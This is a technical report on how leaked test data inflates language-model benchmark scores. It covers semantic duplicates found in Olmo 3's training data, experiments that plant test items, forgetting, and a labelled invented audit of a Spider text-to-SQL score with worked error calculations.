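A training problem can teach the answer to a test problem without resembling it in words or structure. To find such semantic duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open-data model. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

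similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The search had four steps:

1. They computed embeddings for a random 1% of the pretraining data and for all of the data from later training stages, about 260 GB of text. This took two days on eight high-end processors.
2. For each test item, they took 100 candidates from each of five training datasets. All came from the 0.1% of texts most similar to the item, either the closest 100 or a random sample.
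3. Gemini 3 Flash judged every candidate. A pair counted as a duplicate if the training text set the same task, set a more general one, or supplied the insight that the test item needs.
4. Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that the first judge had accepted.

The judges are necessary because similarity alone does not reliably identify duplicates. Even among the most similar pairs, those with a cosine similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were duplicates.

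Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 75.9% of 468 problems from the contest site Codeforces.

The MBPP finding is well supported. The first judge accepted about 40% of the sampled candidates, and in a check against human labels it wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. But the finding is hardly surprising, because MBPP problems are so basic. One is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a line of C that does so. Another is to sort a dictionary by value, and its duplicate is a Python exercise in Chinese. The usual definition of inflation makes little sense here, because a twin model that had never seen any such material would have had no training in elementary programming.

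The evidence for Codeforces is weaker. Spiesberger and colleagues confirmed 1,150 pairs. With up to 500 candidates for each problem, that is roughly one candidate in 200, so even a very low false-positive rate could account for many of the confirmed pairs. The human check covered only 23 Codeforces pairs per category, too few to rule out a rate that low, although the second judge will have removed some errors. About a quarter of the confirmed pairs are near-verbatim copies or paraphrases. Another 63% have a different problem statement and share only the algorithm, and a judge is most likely to confirm pairs of this kind wrongly. However, the true share could be higher, because the search covered just 1% of the pretraining data and the first judge missed some real duplicates.

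Spiesberger and colleagues then ran the standard filters on the pairs they had found.

| Filter | Codeforces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All methods combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The comparison somewhat understates how well the filters work, because Olmo 3's developers had already cleaned the data with a similar method, removing most of the copies that are easiest to catch. The numbers measure what remains after filtering, which is what matters to anyone assessing a developer's claim to have removed the test data.

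Filtering can fail on exact copies too. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test made of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers had reported a ZebraLogic score, which rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. They have since corrected the error.

### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how duplicates affect a score by splitting a benchmark in half, training Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen half), and testing it on the original items of both. They also tested the model on a related benchmark, where a real improvement in skill should show up.

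Spiesberger and colleagues ran the experiment on three benchmarks, each with a related benchmark as a control. They paired MBPP with HumanEval, and ZebraLogic with the science questions in ARC-Challenge. From MuSR, a reasoning test built on long stories, they used the 250 murder mysteries, paired with the detective puzzles in TrueDetective. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked answers for the training items, and they fine-tuned the model on these answers using LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights.

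| Benchmark and training | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MBPP**, before training | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| **MuSR**, before training | 66.0% | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Semantic duplicates (most altered) | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| **ZebraLogic**, before training | 36.9% | 36.9% | 50.1% |
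| Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| Semantic duplicates (paraphrased) | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |

The rows marked "before training" give one score for both halves, because the paper reports only one.

On MBPP, training on exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half, the pattern expected from recall. Training on semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points respectively, so most of the gain also appeared on problems whose duplicates the model had not trained on.

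The effect is clearest on MuSR, where accuracy rose by about 21 points on both halves of the benchmark, whether the model had trained on exact copies or on new stories built from the same plots. Accuracy on TrueDetective stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on the rest of the benchmark but not on related ones.

Shallow generalisation falls between recalling an answer and working it out. Training on some of MuSR's murder mysteries helps the model solve others it never saw, whose solutions it cannot recall. It has learned something about how MuSR's mysteries work, but that is of little use outside MuSR, so the gain still counts as inflation.

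The MuSR results also show how much inflation an auditor can miss by comparing a benchmark's public half with a private one. After training on exact copies, Olmo 3 scored 87.9% on the seen half of MuSR and 87.3% on the unseen half. That 0.6-point gap would not have revealed the 21-point rise in scores.

It is less certain that the gains are confined to the benchmark, because the controls are weak. Random guessing on TrueDetective would score about 24%, and Olmo 3 started at 28%. The puzzles may be too hard for it, in which case its score would have stayed flat even if its reasoning had improved. ARC-Challenge tests school science, so practice at logic puzzles probably wouldn't help much there. ZebraLogic is also a weak control because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of it.

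HumanEval is the best of the three controls, and the pattern does not hold there. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than it raised the score on either half of MBPP. This looks like ordinary learning, in which training on short Python functions with good worked answers made the model better at writing them. Each score has a large standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the 7.2-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP could be chance. The rise on HumanEval is about twice its standard error.

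Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 on texts from its own training data that were similar to the test items but not duplicates. This left its scores at 48.8% on MBPP and between 65% and 69% on MuSR, so similarity of topic alone does not explain the gains. Some of the gains may come from imitating Opus. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the worked answers for MuSR, training on exact copies of the test items raised Olmo 3's score to 82.5%, compared with 87.1% for the same amount of training on Opus's answers.

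A last experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates per test item. From the MBPP search, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 with semantic duplicates of MuSR items, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through this data, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

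The amount of planted data is realistic for each item but not for the whole mixture, in which one example in 20 was a murder mystery from this benchmark, while the clean mixture contained none. A third group of models, trained on new mysteries in MuSR's format but unrelated to the test items, would show whether the duplicates mattered or whether any practice with the format would have had the same effect.

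### Copies, model size and forgetting

Fine-tuning happens late in training and uses little data. Pretraining uses far more, and a test item may appear there only once, followed by billions of other words. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, planted items from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, none of them for coding, in the pretraining data of small models. They included each group of items a fixed number of times and left out 10,000 other items entirely.

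| Model size | Never planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

These models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after the DeepMind model used to establish it. Four copies added 6 points to the smaller model and 15.5 to the larger one. More copies and more parameters both increased the effect.

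Further training on new text reduced the advantage from planted test items. Bordt and colleagues planted items early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model and then continued with five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of new text. Afterwards, the model did no better on items it had seen 144 times than on items it had never seen. When the later training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, some of the advantage remained, so forgetting seems to depend on new material. In a larger test, they planted four copies of each item at an intermediate point in the training of OLMo-7B, which raised its scores by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had gone. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment while training a 1-billion-parameter model and also found that the model almost completely forgot small amounts of contamination.

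Part of the explanation lies in weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the decay setting, the direct contribution of an update made at step s has shrunk by step t to a fraction

w = (1 − γₛ₊₁λ) × (1 − γₛ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − γₜλ)

Forgetting was faster than this in the experiments, so Bordt and colleagues use w as a rough guide for models too expensive to retrain. They estimate that OLMo-7B had forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. These estimates are heuristic, because an early update also influences everything the model learns afterwards.

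Copies of a popular benchmark are scattered through web crawls, and developers shuffle their data, so the benchmark is unlikely to appear only at the start of training. Bordt and colleagues found that test items had the strongest effect when they were spread evenly over training. Kocyigit and colleagues found the same when they planted translation tests in the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. When they inserted 100 copies at a single early point, one German-to-English score rose by about 70 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and about 40 points of that gain remained at the end of training. On average, the inflation was 2.5 times as large in the 8-billion-parameter model as in the smaller one.

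A pretrained model may also forget test items less completely than it appears to. In the planting experiment closest to this report's subject, *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four open models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. They put five copies each of the MBPP test set and GSM8K, a mathematics test, among the first 2 billion tokens. By the end, the contaminated models did about as well as clean ones. They then trained both groups on the benchmarks' training questions, with no test items, using fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The contaminated models again scored higher, in nearly every case by 2 to 4 points.

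After fine-tuning, the models' advantage on code was limited to MBPP. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller advantage on HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that reinforcement learning turned part of the gain from leaked data into general skill.

For any single model, these gaps could be noise. With MBPP's 500 test questions and an accuracy of around 40%, the 95% margin for a difference between two models is about 6 points, before counting random variation between training runs. The evidence is that the gaps point the same way across models and on both tests. If the result holds, a check for contamination right after pretraining is too early to rule it out.

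### Which part of the item leaks, and how long the answer is

Several experiments planted only part of each test item. Kocyigit and colleagues found that planting sentences without their translations, or translations without the originals, had small and inconsistent effects on scores. Planting the two together in the format of the test prompt raised the larger model's scores by up to 30 BLEU points. Planting them in separate documents had an intermediate effect.

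Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, report much the same for code. They tested LLaMA and StarCoder on code from the models' published training data and on slightly altered versions that the models had not seen. Having seen the code made a difference only when inputs and outputs had appeared together in training, which raised scores for code generation by 6% to 22%. Those scores measure similarity to the reference code rather than whether the program works. The alterations may also have made the tasks a little harder, although the researchers tried to keep the complexity the same.

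The length of an answer also affects whether a model can recall all of it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of up to 344 million parameters on data containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Ten copies made almost no difference to the models' scores, while about 100 raised them sharply. Rewording the problems or changing the numbers brought accuracy back to practically zero. Models this small can't solve such problems, so they could score only by recall, and the result is little evidence about larger models that can combine recall with skill.

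To recite a memorised solution, a model has to reproduce it token by token, and random sampling can introduce an error at any token. With 316 copies of the test items planted in the training data, switching from always choosing the most likely token to ordinary random sampling cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

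### Planting a text-to-SQL benchmark

No published study appears to have planted Spider or BIRD in a model's pretraining data. In the closest study, Singh's *LeakScale*, exposure to SQL answers during fine-tuning added 3 to 11 points, but the tasks were artificial and had four possible answers.

The other experiments suggest that Spider is an easy benchmark for models to recall. Its gold queries average fewer than 20 tokens, which leaves few chances for error in reproducing one. The questions and queries appear online side by side, the form of leak that raised scores most. Copies have had years to spread, so they probably appear throughout a model's pretraining data. Fine-tuning collections such as sql-create-context then repeat the material, with little later training to make the model forget it. Today's leading models are also far larger than any in these studies, where larger models gained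 more from the same number of copies.

We can't use these results to estimate how much contamination raises scores on Spider. The effect ranged from nothing to more than 50 points depending on the number of copies, when they appeared in training, the model and the task, and nobody outside the developers knows those details for a closed model. Finding 40 copies of a Spider query in a training corpus would establish contamination, but we have no formula for converting that count into points of execution accuracy.

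A developer could measure the effect directly. It would take a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, choose ten of Spider's 20 development databases, and plant half the questions about each, keeping different wordings of the same question together. A second copy of the checkpoint would get the same amount of unrelated SQL. After both had gone through the usual later training, the developer would compare them on four groups of questions:

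- **Planted questions:** a gain here includes recall of the queries.
- **Other questions about the same ten databases:** a gain here shows what familiarity with a database is worth.
- **Questions about the other ten databases:** a gain here would come from Spider's conventions.
- **New questions in a different style on new databases:** a gain here would be general skill in SQL.

If the contaminated model improved on the first three groups but not the last, that would be shallow generalisation. Ten databases per group is a small sample, so the developer would have to repeat the experiment with other random halves or add Spider's 40 test databases.

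## Auditing one benchmark score from start to finish

Most evaluators cannot plant test items in a model's training data. They can only send prompts through the developer's programming interface (API) and read the answers. They can still learn a good deal if they run each check on unseen questions as well as on the public test.

The audit in this section is invented. A company is considering a closed model that correctly answered 848 of the 1,034 questions (82%) in Spider's development set without being shown any solved examples. The company's evaluator wants to know whether memorised test data contributed to that score. For comparison, the evaluator has 200 new questions on ten new databases, written following Spider's rules.

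### The order of work with API access

The evaluator starts by fixing the model version and the prompt, saving every raw query, and writing down how to interpret each possible result. Without those written interpretations, it is easy to read too much into a chance finding. If five independent checks each give a false alarm 5% of the time, more than a fifth of audits of clean models will produce at least one false alarm.

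| Step | Counts for recall | Counts against recall | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the saved queries with a list of faulty gold queries | The model repeats several arbitrary mistakes | It answers correctly where the gold query is wrong (weak) | How often programmers new to Spider make the same mistakes |
| 2. Remove the schema but keep the question and database name | Correct queries with names that nobody could guess | Sensible queries with wrong names | The same prompt for the new databases |
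| 3. Run recall probes | The model supplies internal ID numbers or odd stored values | It fails every probe (weak) | The same number of attempts on the new databases |
| 4. Rename the tables and columns | A larger drop on Spider than on the new questions | Equal drops, with a narrow margin of error | The same renaming rules on the new databases |
| 5. Compare the scores on the two sets | A higher score on Spider than difficulty explains | Equal scores on equally hard questions | Programmers who write queries for both sets |

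Step 1 comes first because it needs no new model runs. Steps 2 and 3 test for recall, and steps 4 and 5 estimate whether it affects the score. The developer may keep whatever the evaluator sends, so it makes sense to run the new questions within a few days and hold some back for the next model.

The model may reach a correct answer in step 2 by reasoning rather than recall. In the system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a similar test on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. Without search tools or a separate reasoning phase, the model still scored 24.0%. But some of its long answers worked towards the solution from general knowledge. Counting only short answers gave 15.1%, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation. The evaluator should likewise read the model's answers to see how it arrived at its table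 names.

The steps can also give conflicting results. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced gold queries but also handled renamed databases, so it would fail step 2 and pass step 4. It would be fair to conclude that the model has memorised the test and that the audit has not found an effect on its ordinary score.

### What open weights and open training data add

If the model's weights are public, the evaluator can run the model on the company's own computers. The new questions then never reach the developer, and nobody can change the model during the audit. More access allows three further checks.

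| What the evaluator has | Step | Counts for recall or inflation | Counts against it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Compare the probabilities of gold queries with those of equivalent rewrites | The model favours Spider's gold wording by an unusual margin | No extra preference (weak after reinforcement learning) | Gold queries and rewrites for the new databases |
| Training data | Search by string, program structure and meaning | The data contains questions with their queries, and the model does unusually well on those items | No matches in any of the three searches | A model trained on other data, scored on the same items |
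| The training process | Train a twin without the test items | The original model scores higher than its twin | The two score the same, with a narrow margin of error | Repeat runs with other random halves of the test |

Only the twin measures inflation directly. The search can establish contamination, and the probability test can only suggest it.

### The arithmetic of the renaming test

Suppose step 4 gives the following results.

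| | Spider | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,034 | 200 |
| Solved with the original names | 848 (82%) | 148 (74%) |
| Solved with the new names | 755 (73%) | 142 (71%) |
| Solved before but not after | 124 | 18 |
| Solved after but not before | 31 | 12 |
| Drop | 9 points | 3 points |

The difference in differences is 9 − 3, or 6 points. To find its margin of error, give each question a value of 1 if renaming turned a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it did the opposite, and 0 if nothing changed. The average of these values is the drop, D. If c is the share of questions whose outcome changed, the standard error of the drop is

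SE = √((c − D²) / n)

The outcome changed for 15% of the questions in both sets (155 of 1,034 and 30 of 200), so

- Spider: √((0.15 − 0.09²) / 1,034) = 0.0117, or 1.17 points
- New questions: √((0.15 − 0.03²) / 200) = 0.0273, or 2.73 points
- Difference in differences: √(1.17² + 2.73²) = 2.97 points

The 95% interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 2.97, or 0.2 to 11.8 points, which barely excludes zero. The small set of new questions accounts for about 84% of the squared standard error.

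Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats every question as independent. The evaluator renames each database once, so one confusing new column name can spoil many answers. Spider also tends to ask each question in two wordings. If ρ is the correlation between the values of two questions about the same database, and each database has m questions, the squared standard error grows by a factor of about

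1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Spider's development set has about 52 questions per database, and the new set has 20. With a modest ρ of 0.05, the factors are 3.5 and 1.95. The standard error becomes √(1.17² × 3.5 + 2.73² × 1.95), or 4.4 points. The interval now runs from −2.6 to 14.6, which includes zero, so the result no longer shows a clear drop. Instead of guessing ρ, the evaluator can calculate the drop for each database and see how much it varies.

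Running every question more often does not solve this problem. In *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a set of 70 scientific computing tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 attempted each task ten times and succeeded in 52.6% of attempts. If all 700 attempts were independent, the standard error would be 1.9 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives a range of 3.5 to 4.5 points for the models tested. These figures are higher because on most tasks a given model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, so another attempt at the same task adds little information.

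### How many unseen questions would settle it

The evaluator should choose the sample size before the test. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a true difference of 6 points, that requires a standard error of at most 6 / (1.96 + 0.84), or 2.14 points. Spider already contributes 1.17 points. If the questions were independent, the number of new ones needed would be

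n = (0.15 − 0.03²) / (0.0214² − 0.0117²) ≈ 460

That is more than twice as many as the evaluator has. It would be enough to detect an effect of this size but not to measure it well. An interval of ±3 points would take about 1,500 new questions.

The answer changes when questions share databases. With ρ at 0.05, Spider's 20 development databases alone contribute a standard error of 2.2 points, which is already above the limit. New questions alone cannot bring the error below the limit, so the evaluator also has to add public databases. Spider's test set supplies another 40.

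| Assumption | Spider databases | New questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent questions | 20 | About 460 |
| ρ = 0.05 | 20 | No number is enough |
| ρ = 0.05, 20 questions per new database | 60 | About 980, on 49 databases |
| ρ = 0.05, 10 questions per new database | 60 | About 730, on 73 databases |

These numbers are based on the assumption that the test set behaves like the development set. They are also relevant to deciding whether to write more questions or build more databases. A new database usually takes more work, but it adds more information than another question about an existing one.

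Even a clear 6-point result could overstate or understate the inflation, because it would include any benefit from knowing Spider's databases without having seen its questions and exclude any recall that still works after renaming.

### Rescoring without the flagged items

Another approach is to flag the items that a model seems to have memorised and recompute the score without them. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro:

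1. Anthropic combined its Claude-based estimates of memorisation with a simpler rule, which flagged patches that copied many of the gold patch's comments.
2. Anthropic removed a problem from the test for every model if any attempt by any of the models triggered a flag.
3. It rescored Mythos Preview and two older Claude models on the remaining problems.
4. It repeated the calculation at every probability threshold, so that the result would not depend on one arbitrary cut-off.

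At a threshold of 0.7, this removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On the full benchmarks, the lead was 13.1 points on Verified, 9.5 on Multilingual and 24.4 on Pro.

This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is the stronger model, but little evidence about inflation, because one model can still lead when both scores are too high. The two older models did worse as Anthropic put flagged problems back, while Mythos Preview's score stayed about the same. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder problems, but a better model would also do better on hard problems, so either explanation could account for the pattern.

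Anthropic gave less detail for Claude Opus 4.7. The model scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. Anthropic said in a footnote that the improvement holds without the flagged problems. The blogger ddxgz, in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, objects that Anthropic published neither the list of flagged problems nor the rescored result. The 64.3% therefore includes the flagged problems, although Raghavendra and colleagues say Anthropic excluded them from its headline scores.

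Developers have since moved away from SWE-bench Verified at different speeds. OpenAI no longer reports it, and the June table in R&D World (2026) has no Verified score for GPT-5.5 but lists 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's April comparison listed 80.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. By September, Anthropic had dropped Verified from its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It gave 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro, with no rescored figure beside it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has since announced the release of their successors.

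Rescoring can mislead in either direction. Suppose the evaluator in the invented audit flags 134 Spider questions because the model's query is nearly identical to the gold query. The table compares the model with two hypothetical versions of it that were not trained on the test data.

| | 134 flagged questions | Other 900 questions | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 128 solved | 720 solved (80.0%) | 848 solved (82.0%) |
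| Twin, if the flagged questions are merely easy | 128 | 720 | 848 (82.0%) |
| Twin, if the flags miss reworded copies | 110 | 660 | 770 (74.5%) |

The evaluator sees only the first row, in which the score falls from 82% to 80%. If the flagged questions are short ones with a single obvious query, the twin does just as well and the original score was not inflated. Flags based on similarity to the gold query are prone to suggesting inflation where there is none, because they mostly pick out questions the model solved, and removing those lowers even a clean model's score.

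In the last row, the model also trained on reworded copies of many other questions and answers them in its own style. The flags miss these questions, and the rescored result of 80% is still well above the clean score of 74.5%. The evaluator can check for false alarms by applying the same flags to the new questions, where any flag is wrong. Missed copies are harder to detect without the training data.

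Some problems do not fit either group. On one SWE-bench problem, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then wrote a final patch with exactly the same helper functions as the gold patch. Removing that problem also discards evidence that the model could solve it.

### Inferences that fail

A low score limits how many complete, correct answers a model can have recalled, but it doesn't show that the model recalled none. Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati (2026), in *ASAD*, use a repair rate of 32.5% to make an argument like "the score is far from perfect, so the model memorised nothing". They used three established public benchmarks to test a system that assembles a team of language-model agents for each bug. A model could reach the same rate by recalling the fixes for 20 bugs in 100 and repairing 12 or 13 of the other 80 without recall.

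A score is more informative when the evaluator knows how many items can be solved from the prompt. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one task from the Python project pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the task description never mentions. Without the 82 faulty tasks, 418 of the 500 remain, or 83.6%. Claude Mythos 5's score of 95.5% therefore includes about 60 tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. As with the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the model could have solved these through recall or good inference from the surrounding code.

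A model may have seen an answer even if it cannot quote it. OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Pro found signs of contamination but no complete gold patch. In one system card, Anthropic reports signs of memorisation in patches for SWE-bench Pro, but also describes the benchmark as having no public leakage of its answers.

A benchmark can be newer than the first model with a given name and still overlap with a later version's training data, so an auditor needs the knowledge cutoff of the exact version tested. Claude Mythos 5 was already out in June 2026, but Mythos 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of that same month. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools on 49 problems from ArXivMath, a mathematics benchmark, that were taken from papers posted in June 2026. Anthropic says it cannot rule out contamination because some of the papers may have been in the training data. The age of the source material also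 matters, as the code that Claude models copied in the E2E-SWE tasks shows.

Contamination does not always raise the score. Anthropic searched its own training data for CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and found most of the question and answer pairs there. It then changed 100 items so that each had a different answer but about the same difficulty. Mythos Preview scored higher on the changed items than on the originals, as did one Google model and one OpenAI model. Large inflation is therefore unlikely, although the changed items may have been slightly easier, and 100 items are too few to rule out an effect of several points.

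### What to disclose with a zero-shot score

A reader can judge a zero-shot score only if the report gives enough detail to repeat the test and to see what the evaluator checked. It should include:

- the exact model version, the dates of the test and the training cutoff, with any gap between the cutoff and the release date;
- the benchmark's version and split, and whether the gold answers include later corrections;
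- the full prompt, including the schema format, sample rows and hints, and any tools or web access;
- the scoring rule, the number of runs and the raw outputs;
- every contamination check, including those that found nothing, with the result on the control;
- the rule for flagging items, the list of flagged items, and the score with and without them;
- the score on an unseen set, who has had access to that set, and a margin of error that allows for shared databases.

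Developers already disclose some of this. Anthropic averaged its SWE-bench scores over five runs. On ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks and stated its rule for excluding them. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, it published the list of websites the model was not allowed to open, since an agent with web access can look up an answer.

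Sometimes the evaluator cannot estimate the effect of a leak. Anthropic found many images from the MMMU-Pro test in its training data and could not make enough equally difficult variants to measure the effect. It left the score out of the Mythos Preview system card.

In the invented audit, the model solved 82% of Spider's development set and 74% of 200 new questions. Renaming the schema lowered the score by 6 points more on Spider than on the new questions, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 15 after accounting for questions that share a database. The test was too small to show whether the model relied on familiar names.
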